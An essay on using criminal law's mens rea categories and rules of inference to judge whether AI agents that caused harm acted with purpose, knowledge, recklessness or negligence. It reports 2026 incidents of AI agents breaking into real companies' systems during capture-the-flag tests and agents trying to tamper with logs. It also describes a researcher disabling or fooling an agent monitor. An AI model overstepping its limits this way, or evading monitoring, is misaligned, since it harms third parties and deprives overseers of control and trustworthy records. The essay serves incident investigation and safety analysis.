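# Inferring purpose, knowledge and recklessness from conduct: criminal law as a template for judging harmful AI actions

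## Why courts infer states of mind, and what records an AI agent leaves

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a crime requires in addition to the forbidden act. In common-law countries, the prosecution must prove both for most serious offenses. Nobody can observe another person's mind, so jurors infer the defendant's state of mind from what the defendant did, and courts have developed rules for doing so. In the summer of 2026, people investigating AI systems faced a similar problem. AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the computers of real companies during tests. The investigators had detailed logs of what the agents did, and wanted to know whether the agents had sought the harm, had known it was coming, or had only run the risk of it.

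The same harm can be murder or no crime, depending on the defendant's state of mind. Take a driver who hits and kills a pedestrian. If he steered at her because he wanted her dead, he has committed murder. If he was racing down a crowded street and knew he might kill someone, most American states would treat the death as some form of manslaughter. If he was driving carefully and she stepped out from behind a parked van, he has committed no crime. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many American states drew on for their own codes, grades guilty states of mind as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The grade can be the difference between decades in prison and a few years.

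Direct proof of a state of mind is rare. According to DocMcKee's *Determining Culpability*, a chapter of an open textbook, testimony such as a confession is the only direct evidence of a suspect's mental state. Other evidence is circumstantial, which means it proves a fact by inference from other facts. The headnote to the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Johnson & Carroll v. State* (1982) states that intent is "not ordinarily capable of proof by direct evidence", so jurors must infer it from the circumstances. In a 2014 case that Alexi excerpts, a California appeals court held that circumstantial evidence of a state of mind is as sufficient as direct evidence to support a conviction.

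New Mexico's model jury instruction, which NMOneSource publishes as *General criminal intent*, says jurors may infer intent from circumstances such as the manner in which the defendant acted, the means he used, his conduct and any statements he made. DocMcKee describes a similar inference in another Arkansas case, *Easter v. State* (1991), where the court held that jurors could reasonably infer a purpose to kill from the type of weapon, the way the killer used it and the location of the wounds.

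The Massachusetts model jury instruction *Intent* (2009) says that "it is obviously impossible to look directly into a person's mind," but that in everyday affairs people often have to judge others' state of mind from their actions. The judge may then invite jurors, but not order them, to infer that a person ordinarily intends the natural and probable consequences of his deliberate acts. Lawyers call this a permissive inference, meaning one that jurors may draw from a proven fact but do not have to.

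These inferences all depend on what jurors already know about people. According to the Arkansas headnote, jurors may also use their common knowledge and experience, and it is hard to see how they could do otherwise. A juror who hears that a man bought a knife, waited three hours outside a house and stabbed the owner has a good idea of what he intended, because the juror is also a person. Jurors can't draw on the same shared experience when they judge a language model.

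### Four break-ins during tests

The AI company Anthropic disclosed four such incidents in 2026, three on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the fourth on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. The evaluation firm Irregular had built the exercises, and Anthropic's Claude models ran in them without the cyber safeguards that ship with released versions, since the aim was to measure what the models could do. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. No prompt stated which systems were in bounds. Over seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, four different models got into real organizations'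 systems. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations by the time of its July post, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The models did not have to break out of anything to do this, and Axios corrected its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, on that point. The absence of a breakout made an innocent explanation attractive. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (roughly, how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend). Its reason was that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that they were simulated.

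By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now held that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Courts would recognize this as the mistake investigators make when they take a suspect's word for what he believed.

### What the answer changes

Suppose two agents each wipe a company's customer database, one because it wanted to destroy the data and the other in the course of searching for a password. The first agent's harm is sought and the second's is incidental, though the logs may contain the same command. The distinction matters for predicting what each agent will do next. If the company locks the database, the first agent will look for another way to destroy the data, while the second will lose interest in the database once it finds the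 password elsewhere. The second agent is still dangerous because agents get many tasks, and one that destroys whatever is in its way will do so on any task where something fragile blocks its goal.

The remedy differs as well. If the models in the four incidents honestly mistook real systems for props, an accurate description of their surroundings should do much to fix the problem. If they noticed signs that the systems were real and disregarded them, better information will do little, and the correction has to come from training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published between the two incident reports, shows that the company had not settled this question of mens rea. Anthropic wrote that its conclusions depended on how far the models had worked out that the internet was real and on whether they "knowingly disregarded" signs of it.

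In the meantime, Anthropic took precautions to cover the possible answers. It told outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, to check that each exercise had a solution, and to seal the test environment properly. Sealing works whatever the agent's state of mind, but a legitimate way out helps only if the agent is not intent on the harm. There is some evidence that at least one of the models was not. In replays where Anthropic let that model end the task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of the point where its assigned target had gone down.

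METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, called for this kind of inquiry across the industry after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish the "motives" behind an agent's misbehavior, how training produced them, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents, in The Decoder's words, "deliberately acted against their users' intentions", a description that already includes an inference about the agents' states of mind.

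The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) pointed out that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. Investigators can use a criminal trial's methods for establishing what a defendant did, and with what state of mind, without punishing a model or deciding whether it can deserve anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes as its models aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, where people collect data on accidents and near-misses to find root causes.

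### What there is to borrow

The law has three things to lend here: its categories, its rules of inference and its standards of proof.

Some of criminal law's terms for states of mind already appear in descriptions of AI models. Anthropic lists "recklessness" as one of the two faults it found in its models and calls one model's assessment of its situation "negligent". But it defines recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A criminal lawyer would also require that the defendant was aware of the risk and consciously disregarded it. An agent that never noticed the risk could therefore be reckless by Anthropic's definition but at most negligent by the lawyer's. It is also hard to say whether "aware" can have a definite meaning for a language model.

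Courts infer states of mind using rules more specific than the general advice to look at the circumstances. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit has one pattern instruction headed "Inferring Required Mental State" and another headed "Deliberate Ignorance", and case law contains many more rules. Each rule amounts to a claim that certain conduct is good evidence of a certain state of mind. These claims rest on centuries of experience with people, so someone would have to check each one separately for AI agents.

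A standard of proof sets how sure the fact-finder must be. The Sixth Circuit's model wording, reproduced in an opinion on FindLaw, defines proof beyond a reasonable doubt as proof so convincing that "you would not hesitate to rely and act on it" in the most important decisions of your life. Anthropic uses a looser scale, on which some evidence "weakly suggests" a conclusion, and it names no threshold at which a reader should conclude that a model knew what it was doing. It would be odd to apply the criminal threshold to models unchanged, because courts set it that high to avoid the terrible wrong of convicting an innocent person, while retraining an innocent model mostly just costs money.

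### The records

An AI agent's transcript is a full record of its run, including its reasoning text, its actions and the results those actions returned. One of the incident runs has about 1,880 numbered actions, so an investigator can cite the reasoning text before action 81 much as a lawyer cites a line of testimony. Security cameras and phone records give prosecutors only fragments of such a record.

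Complete records are too large for any human to read in full. Anthropic's July search used AI to search 141,006 test runs, but it missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic says an initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The expanded search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

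A transcript can also contain material that the agent no longer had when it acted. Long runs go through "compaction", in which software condenses earlier material to make room, and one model's answers about whether its actions were affecting real systems changed abruptly after a compaction. So a warning at action 100 does not prove that the agent still had it at action 1,400. Agents may also try to alter the record. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and the safety group Redwood Research, reports that agents there tried to tamper with logs.

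The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers, is the part of the transcript that bears most directly on state of mind. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls it a kind of "thinking aloud". The closest human equivalent is a diary that a burglar keeps during the burglary. An experiment in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests how useful such a record can be. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic posed as a misbehaving model and, with modest effort, managed to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's agents. METR concluded that the software would have caught the scheme almost immediately if it had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Still, models do not write down everything that drives them, as Anthropic acknowledges, and their reasoning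 text, like a diary, can be self-serving.

Investigators can also question the model. Anthropic does this by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point, inserting a message from a human with a question, such as whether the systems are real, and collecting the model's answer. This resembles a police interview, except that investigators can question the model partway through the act, then return to the same point and try different wording without the model remembering the first attempt. The wording matters a good deal, as it does with leading questions in court. "What's going on?" frequently drew a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

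In resampling, investigators restart the model from some point in the transcript, often after editing the evidence in front of it, and see whether it still takes the harmful action. Human trials have no counterpart to this. Lawyers can only argue about whether a defendant would have fired had he known the gun was loaded, but investigators can change the equivalent fact in a model's transcript and rerun it many times. Repetition also helps to separate what an agent happened to do from what it tends to do. The one model that broke off its attack upon recognizing a real company did so in only 5.5 percent of replays from that moment. The replays are imperfect, however, because another model often has to invent the responses of the outside systems, and the agent may simply continue the bad behavior already in its context.

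Courts also have no equivalent of readings of a model's internal activity. Anthropic used two tools on the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Natural language autoencoders turn activations into a paragraph of plain English. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average one that comes just before a given word, such as "perhaps". An investigator can use these tools to look for doubt that the model didn't write down. But the autoencoders' descriptions sometimes contain fabricated details, and the template lens gives only a single word's score, so Anthropic takes a result seriously mainly when both tools support it.

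Of these kinds of evidence, Anthropic puts the most trust in the chain of thought and the follow-up answers because, it says, researchers have the most experience interpreting them. These are the equivalent of a suspect's own account, and both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. Resampling and internal readings do not depend on the model's self-report, but small choices in how investigators set them up can sway the results. AI graders also did much of the scoring, and Anthropic's staff could not check every label by hand. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort any single percentage but has less effect on a comparison between two versions of the same scene, so Anthropic has the most confidence in such comparisons.

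## The four culpability levels of the Model Penal Code

Evidence about a defendant's state of mind is of little use until someone has defined that state of mind. For most of the history of American criminal law, statutes and judges used words such as "maliciously", "corruptly" and "wantonly", often without defining them, and the same word could mean different things in different crimes. *Mens Rea*, Foster's (2021) survey for the Congressional Research Service, reports that there were nearly eighty of these terms.

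Lawyers had tried to bring some order by dividing crimes into "general intent" and "specific intent" crimes. *Solving General and Specific Intent* (Cheian, 2025) traces the division to a compromise over drunk offenders, who could plead intoxication as a defense to specific intent crimes but not to the others. Courts then gave the two terms so many definitions that the Supreme Court has called them "overlapping and, frankly, confusing".

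The confusion could matter a great deal in a murder trial. In *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), Simons describes the case of a nanny accused of shaking a baby to death. The judge told jurors to decide whether she had acted with "malice" by asking what a reasonable person with her information would have realized about the danger. The instruction sounded demanding because it contained the words "intentional" and "known", but it required only ordinary negligence. Simons points out that under this instruction, a new driver who deliberately changes lanes on a busy highway, forgets to check the blind spot and kills someone would be guilty of murder.

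The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the *Model Penal Code* to give legislatures a better model for their criminal codes. Herbert Wechsler, its chief drafter, complained in *On Culpability and Crime* that court decisions about states of mind were too often "imprecise in analysis and inconsistent in results". The Code's four levels replaced the old terms for states of mind, and Foster cites a count of 34 states whose criminal codes it influenced. Congress never adopted the Code's definitions, and a commission it set up in 1966 found 78 different terms for states of mind in Title 18, the main body of federal criminal law.

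### The definitions

Section 2.02(1) requires one of the four levels for each material element of a crime, meaning each part of the offense for which the prosecution must prove a state of mind. Minor violations and some offenses outside the Code are exempt. An element can concern the nature of the defendant's conduct, the circumstances around it, or its result, and the definitions of the levels vary slightly with the kind of element.

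| Level | Nature of the conduct | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Such conduct is his "conscious object" | He is aware of them, or "believes or hopes that they exist" | His conscious object is "to cause such a result" |
| Knowledge | He is "aware that his conduct is of that nature" | He is aware "that such circumstances exist" | He is aware that the result is "practically certain" |
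| Recklessness | No separate definition | He "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that they exist | He consciously disregards such a risk that the result will follow |
| Negligence | No separate definition | He "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that they exist | He should be aware of such a risk that the result will follow |

For the results of conduct, purpose depends on what the person is trying to cause, and the other three levels depend on what he realizes or should realize. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

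The Code defines purpose differently for circumstances. A thief doesn't try to make a painting belong to someone else, so to act purposely with respect to its ownership, he need only know, believe or hope that it does. Simons has found no reported case that depended on hope alone, and suggests treating purpose about a circumstance as knowledge.

The two gaps in the table have puzzled commentators. Foster reports that some think the drafters expected the question never to arise, while others conclude that knowledge is the minimum for conduct. Simons would rather drop the conduct column. If somebody throws a man into a building, it makes little sense to ask whether the man was reckless about "entering" it, because the lack of a voluntary act already decides the case.

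The Code also puts no number on "practically certain". Simons asks whether it means close to 100 percent or whether 80 percent would do.

### One act, several states of mind

Before the Code, lawyers tended to look for one state of mind that applied to a whole crime. Under the Code, they identify the state of mind required for each element of the crime, an approach known as element analysis.

Cheian illustrates the elements with a federal statute against interfering with an aircraft's crew by assaulting or intimidating them. In the example, a passenger yells and curses at the flight attendants, who are so shaken that they fail to give the safety demonstration properly. His conduct is yelling, and the nature of that conduct is that it is intimidating. His being on an aircraft is a circumstance, and the botched demonstration is the result. He may have yelled on purpose, known that he was on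 a plane, and never considered whether he was frightening anyone, so there is no single answer to whether he "intended" the crime. In *United States v. Hicks*, a case under an earlier version of this statute, a federal appeals court upheld a conviction without requiring that the passenger know his behavior was intimidating.

Element analysis clears up some of the argument over the four break-ins during Anthropic's tests. Suppose the offense is entering a computer system without its owner's permission. The models set out to get into the systems, so their conduct was purposeful, if that word can apply to a model. Whether a system belonged to a real organization that had given no permission is a circumstance. Anthropic changed its mind between July and September about how the models had treated the evidence for that circumstance. Asking whether the models "intended" the break-ins confuses the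 question about conduct with the question about the circumstance.

Under section 2.04(1) of the Code, a mistake of fact is a defense if it rules out the state of mind that an element requires. A model that honestly took a company's server for a practice target did not know that the server was real, so it would have a defense if the offense required that knowledge. If the offense required only recklessness, the mistake would be no defense for a model that had noticed a serious risk that the server was real and carried on regardless.

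When the grade of an offense depends on the level of culpability, section 2.02(10) sets the grade by the lowest level the prosecution has established for any material element. Someone who purposely enters a system but is only reckless about who owns it would therefore be guilty of the offense at the grade for recklessness.

Many statutes name no state of mind, or name one without attaching it to any particular element. If a statute is silent, recklessness is enough under section 2.02(3). If it names one level for the offense as a whole, section 2.02(4) applies that level to every material element unless the legislature plainly meant otherwise. Foster gives the example of a law against knowingly killing a house pigeon. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant knew he was killing something and knew it was a house pigeon. H2O's *MPC rules of construction*, a page from an open casebook,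 compares these rules to computer algorithms.

### Higher levels satisfy lower ones

Under section 2.02(5), proof of a higher level of culpability satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a man is charged with recklessly damaging a car, proof that he did it on purpose establishes recklessness.

In court, each culpability level is a minimum. A conviction for reckless damage establishes that the defendant was at least reckless, but he may have acted knowingly or purposely. A finding of this kind is therefore not enough to classify an AI incident as merely reckless rather than purposeful. An investigator would also have to show that purpose and knowledge were absent, which a prosecutor with a recklessness charge has no reason to do.

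### Means, side effects and conditions

A person can cause harm purposely without wanting it for its own sake. If a man kills his uncle for the inheritance, the death is a step in his plan, so it is his conscious object to cause it even if he is fond of his uncle. Antill makes the general point in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* (2022) that someone may regret a means and still intend it.

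Under the Code, a person who knows that a side effect is virtually certain causes it knowingly, not purposely. *Frequently Used Mens Rea Terms*, a section of a criminal law treatise, gives the example of a man who blows up a plane to kill his wife and prays that the other hundred people on board will live. At common law he killed them all "intentionally", because he knew that their deaths were virtually certain. The Code uses "intentionally" only as another word for "purposely", so it treats him as killing his wife purposely and the others knowingly. Both are murder under the Code, but the distinction can matter for other crimes.

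Antill borrows a way to tell a means from a side effect from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a person switches it to another track, where it will kill a bystander. In another, a person pushes a bystander in front of it to stop it. If the bystander starts to get away, the person at the switch is relieved, but the person who pushed has to stop him from escaping, because the plan doesn't work without him on the track. Investigators could try something similar on an AI agent by resampling from a point where the harm has failed to occur. If the agent goes back and causes the harm anyway, the harm was probably part of the plan.

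Under Section 2.02(6), a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law exists to prevent. Foster illustrates this with theft, which requires a purpose to deprive the owner permanently. A man who takes property and means to keep it unless he wins the lottery has that purpose, but one who means to keep it only if it turns out to be his own arguably does not.

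In *Holloway aka Ali v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar result under a federal carjacking law that required an intent to cause death or serious bodily harm. Holloway's accomplice testified that they had planned to take cars without hurting the drivers, but that he would have used his gun on anyone who gave him a "hard time". With two justices dissenting, the Court held that an intent to harm the driver if necessary was enough, but that an empty threat was not.

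### An invented example: the deleted records

Suppose a company has an AI agent that prepares its nightly reports, and one night the disk is too full for the job. The agent runs a single command that empties a large folder. Most of the folder is scratch files from earlier jobs, but it also holds the only copy of the company's customer records. Suppose also that a statute forbids destroying someone else's records. The command and the damage are the same in all five variants, and the culpability level given for each applies to the result, the destruction of the records. The example assumes that an agent can want and notice things, which is open to dispute.

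In the first variant, the records contain evidence that one of the agent's earlier reports was wrong, and the agent wants to destroy them. The full disk is an excuse. The agent acts with purpose because destroying the records is its goal.

In the second case, the agent realizes that deleting the scratch files alone won't free enough space, so it empties the folder to get the space the records occupy as well. It would have left the records alone if the disk were bigger, but it still deletes them purposely, because its plan works only if they are gone. If someone restored them halfway through the job, the agent would have to delete them again. The agent would also be acting purposely if it had decided beforehand to delete the records only if the scratch files weren't enough, since a conditional purpose is still a purpose.

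In the third, deleting the scratch files alone would free plenty of space. The agent knows that the records are in the folder and that no other copy exists, but it empties the whole folder because that is quicker than sorting through it. The agent acts with knowledge because it is practically certain that it will destroy the records. Its plan doesn't depend on destroying them, since the reports would run just as well if the records somehow survived.

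In the fourth case, the agent sees a file called "customers" and thinks the folder may well hold records with no backup. It could check in a few seconds but runs the command without looking. This is recklessness, because the agent is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without a good reason.

In the fifth, the agent never considers that the folder might hold anything except scratch files, even though it has just read a listing that shows the customer records by name. This is negligence if the oversight is a gross deviation from reasonable care, because the agent was unaware of a risk it should have seen.

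The second and third variants might leave very similar logs, since in both the agent knows what it is deleting and would have preferred to free up space elsewhere. They differ in whether the agent believed it needed the records' space. An investigator can at least check how much space the scratch files took up and whether the agent had seen that figure.

The culpability level also depends on how the offense is worded. Suppose the crime were causing a company financial loss instead of destroying its records. The agent in the second variant needed the disk space, and the company's loss did nothing to provide it. The agent's culpability would therefore drop from purpose to knowledge, if it was practically certain that the loss would follow.

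### What "incidental" leaves out

People who call an AI agent's harm "incidental" usually mean that the agent was pursuing another goal. In that sense, the last four variants are all incidental, although they fall under purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence respectively. A pure accident would also be incidental. For example, if an administrator had assured the agent that the folder held only scratch files, and nothing suggested otherwise, the agent would probably not even be negligent.

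Restricting the word to side effects would exclude the second variant, but it would still group an agent that knew it was destroying the records with one that did not know. Anthropic's definition of recklessness is similarly broad, since it fits the second and third variants at least as well as the fourth.

In another respect, "incidental" covers less than the Code's levels, because it describes only results, while the levels also apply to circumstances, such as whether a server belongs to a real company. An investigator could establish that damage to a server was incidental without knowing whether the agent realized the server was real.

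Labeling a harm "incidental" usually leaves open whether it was a means to the agent's goal or a by-product. An agent that wipes a database while searching for a password may have had to wipe it to reach the password, in which case it destroyed the data on purpose. Or the wipe may have been a by-product that the agent foresaw, risked or never thought of.

### Criticisms of the hierarchy

The Code ranks its levels from purpose down to negligence, so proof of a higher level satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Simons, who calls the Code's approach "a tremendous advance", doubts that the ranking always matches how much a person is to blame. Someone who fires a gun into an occupied house may be only reckless about killing, since he doesn't know that anyone will die. If someone does die, the Code can still treat him as a murderer, under a special provision for recklessness that shows "extreme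 indifference to the value of human life". The drafters had limited themselves to four levels but added this provision for murder. The law also sometimes punishes people who avoid learning a fact as though they had known it.

Recklessness is not always worse than negligence either. Simons compares two babysitters. One makes no effort to check whether the baby is safe, so the danger never occurs to her. The other knows it is risky to leave the baby on a bed for a minute, but does so to help another child. The Code would call the first negligent and the second reckless, and it is hard to see why the second deserves more blame.

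Antill thinks such reversals are common, at least on one popular theory, which holds that people are to blame to the extent that their actions show too little regard for others. For example, one driver might hurry home for no strong reason, thinking there is a 50 percent chance that she is speeding, while another deliberately speeds because she is late to relieve a babysitter.

If hurrying is worth X to the first driver and she gives the danger of speeding a weight of W, she will take a 50 percent chance of speeding when half of W is less than X, so W can be anything up to 2X. The second driver is certain that she is speeding, so she must give the danger less weight than the value of getting home. If getting home is worth more than 2X to her, she may care more about other people on the road than the first driver does, even though her offense is purposeful and the first driver's is only reckless.

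Antill expects the worst mismatches in homicide. A landlord may know that an outdated fire alarm has a five percent chance of leading to a tenant's death, and still decline to pay for a new one. Antill contrasts this landlord with a woman who kills an abusive partner, and cites research in which between 75 and 93 percent of female killers, particularly those who had killed partners, reported that the victim had assaulted or abused them. The comparison sets some of the most sympathetic deliberate killers against an unusually callous reckless one, so it shows that the order of culpability can reverse but not how often it does. *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law* (Antill, 2025) again questions the assumption that intended harm deserves greater liability than a foreseeable risk of the same harm, with the reluctant offender as a central case.

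None of this is a strong reason to return to "malice". Purpose and knowledge are descriptive tests, which Simons notes are usually easier to apply and leave jurors less room to import their own values. This advantage is even greater with AI agents, because an investigator can ask whether an agent's plan depended on destroying the records without first deciding whether an AI system can be to blame for anything.

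The Code has no general level for indifference, which means not caring whether the harm happens. Simons considers widening recklessness to include people who are unaware of a risk because they don't care about it. But the standard would be vague and, if applied carelessly, could punish people for bad character instead of for what they did. He imagines a driver who carelessly backs over a child and then laughs, which is despicable but had no effect on the driving.

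Indifference affects what an agent will do next. Antill imagines two people with the same goal, one of whom will reluctantly kill as a means to it, while the other doesn't care who dies in the process. If a slower but harmless route opens up, the reluctant killer will take it, and the indifferent one will have no reason to. The same could be true of the agents that deleted the records. If the company attached a slow but empty second disk, the agent in the second variant might well use it, even though it had destroyed the records purposely. The agent in the third variant destroyed them knowingly, which is a lower level of culpability, but it could already have sorted the files instead and didn't.

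## Whether purpose and knowledge can be defined for an AI system

The invented examples of agents deleting customer records described the agents as wanting some things and noticing others. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that present-day AI programs lack the kind of intentions people form. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask whether an agent sought a harm. Where liability depends on intention, a company could also escape it by handing the work to a program that has no intentions.

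Suppose someone asks a language model to list another person's crimes, and it invents some. If that person is a public figure, an American court would normally ask whether the author knew the accusations were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin think this question is meaningless for a language model. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care to prevent such output, much as a court does with a defective product.

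Courts often judge people by objective standards like this, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes a 1954 case in which a court enforced an offer that was supposedly a joke, because the other party could reasonably have taken it seriously. It also cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline responsible for false information from its chatbot, without needing to work out what the chatbot had meant.

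Ayres and Balkin think the best reason to ask what a defendant actually thought is to protect human liberty, and a program has no such liberty to protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man who had sent threatening messages had some awareness that they were threatening. Otherwise, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of being prosecuted by mistake.

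Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that nobody may be able to tell why an AI system did something. Lawyers can cross-examine people and read their e-mails to learn why they acted, but a neural network spreads its decisions across thousands of artificial neurons, and even its creators may be unable to trace them or foresee the result. Bathaee would keep the ordinary tests of intent, to some extent, where AI only helps a person decide. Where it acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits its creators or users had set and how closely they had monitored it.

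Bathaee assumed that an opaque system could not communicate its reasons. The agents of 2026 write out their reasoning at length, which weakens this point, although the text may not match what drives them. Ayres and Balkin propose that, where the law requires intention, an AI program should be presumed to intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Their proposal settles who should pay for the harm, but it is little help in sorting harmful actions, because the agent that wanted to destroy a database and the one that was only looking for a password would both be presumed to have intended the loss.

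### Definitions by function

One reply is that purpose and knowledge are mostly a matter of how something behaves and processes information, so a machine could have them even if it has no feelings. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what would frustrate it. People already attribute intentions to animals on similar grounds. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food, and it is hard to describe this without saying what the hook is for.

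The crows are an example from Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, which draws mainly on English and American law. Ashton's direct intent corresponds roughly to the Model Penal Code's purpose. An agent directly intends a result x by taking an action a if it had alternatives, can observe or infer x, foresees that a can cause x, and aims at x. The aim is explicit if the agent wants x. It is implicit if some alternative action b was less likely to cause x:

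P(x | b) < P(x | a)

Here P(x | a) is the agent's own estimate of the probability of x if the agent does a. An agent also directly intends whatever it must bring about to reach its goal.

Ashton's oblique intent is close to the Code's knowledge and covers side effects. An agent that intends a result y by doing a also obliquely intends x if x is almost certain to follow from the action, or from the action together with y:

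P(x | a) ≈ 1, or P(x | a, y) ≈ 1

The condition involving y matters when a plan may fail. Ashton imagines someone who plants an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. The Code would require that planting the bomb be practically certain to kill them, and a 10 percent chance does not meet that requirement.

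The implicit-aim clause is much broader than it looks. Under it, the bomber directly intends the deaths as well, because leaving the bomb at home would have been less likely to kill anyone. This removes the difference between direct and oblique intent. An agent could nearly always have done something safer, so almost any risk it foresaw would count as a purpose. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting what courts do when someone fires a gun at a person's head. The choice of action is excellent evidence of purpose in that case, but it does not work well as a definition.

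Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask instead what the agent would have done if its action made no difference to the outcome. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. This means that it assigns each outcome a number for how much it values it, weights the numbers by how likely the outcomes are, and picks the action with the highest total. The agent does a intending to affect an outcome O if

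EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with O as a would make it)

EU stands for expected utility, and b is the best of the alternatives the investigator compares with a. The right-hand side is the expected utility b would have if O turned out as it would have under a. If b is then at least as good as a, the agent has no remaining reason to do a.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis wouldn't plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. He would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway, so he doesn't intend to affect whether she dies. If he wanted them both dead, fixing only one death might not stop him. The investigator may therefore fix several outcomes at once, provided that no smaller set would be enough to change his decision.

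To intend a particular outcome, such as Rufus's death, the agent must also think it possible and value it at least as highly as any other possible value of O. Otherwise a surgeon whose patient died in a risky operation would count as having intended the death, since he operated to affect whether the patient lived.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in this last condition. They imagine a recommendation algorithm that gains utility when a user keeps watching, and gains the most when the user falls asleep with the app on, which it cannot influence. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, it intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. Ward and colleagues therefore tie intention to particular settings, meaning particular ways that chance might turn out:

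E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as π would make it in W]

The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and π′ is an alternative policy. U is the agent's total utility, and E[U] is its expected value. Y is a set of outcomes that includes the one in question, and W is the set of settings in which the investigator fixes those outcomes. Neither set may contain more than is needed for the inequality to hold. With this change, the algorithm counts as intending the user to watch only in settings where its own choice determines whether the user watches.

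Neither account covers harm that the agent foresees but that doesn't serve its goals. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, but under the Code he destroys it knowingly. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, makes a similar point about the plane bomber and adds oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account and a related one.

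### Two plans for a full computer

Suppose an agent has to finish a job by morning on a shared computer whose memory is full. It can restart the computer or wait. The restart has a 60 percent chance of working. If it works, it clears the memory, so the job finishes but another team loses its unsaved work. If it fails, the job stays unfinished and the work is safe. Waiting gives the job a 30 percent chance of finishing and puts nobody's work at risk. The agent values the finished job at 10 and the other team's loss at −2, so

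EU(restart) = 0.6 × (10 − 2) = 4.8

EU(wait) = 0.3 × 10 = 3

and it restarts the computer.

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, the agent intends to finish the job if it would stop choosing to restart once waiting had the same 60 percent chance of finishing it. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, more than the 4.8 for restarting, so the agent restarts in order to finish the job. If waiting instead kept its original chance of finishing the job but had the same 60 percent chance of the loss as restarting, it would be worth 3 − (0.6 × 2) = 1.8. The agent would still restart, so it does not intend the loss. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same answer, but the other tests do not.

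| Test | The other team's loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent, implicit aim | Purposeful | Waiting was less likely to cause it |
| Oblique intent | Known | It is certain if the restart works |
| Model Penal Code | Reckless, if the risk was unjustifiable | 60 percent is not practical certainty |
| Both expected-utility tests | Not intended | The agent would restart even if the loss were coming anyway |

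If the restart were 99 percent likely to work, the loss would probably count as knowingly caused under the Code, but it would still not count as intended under the expected-utility tests.

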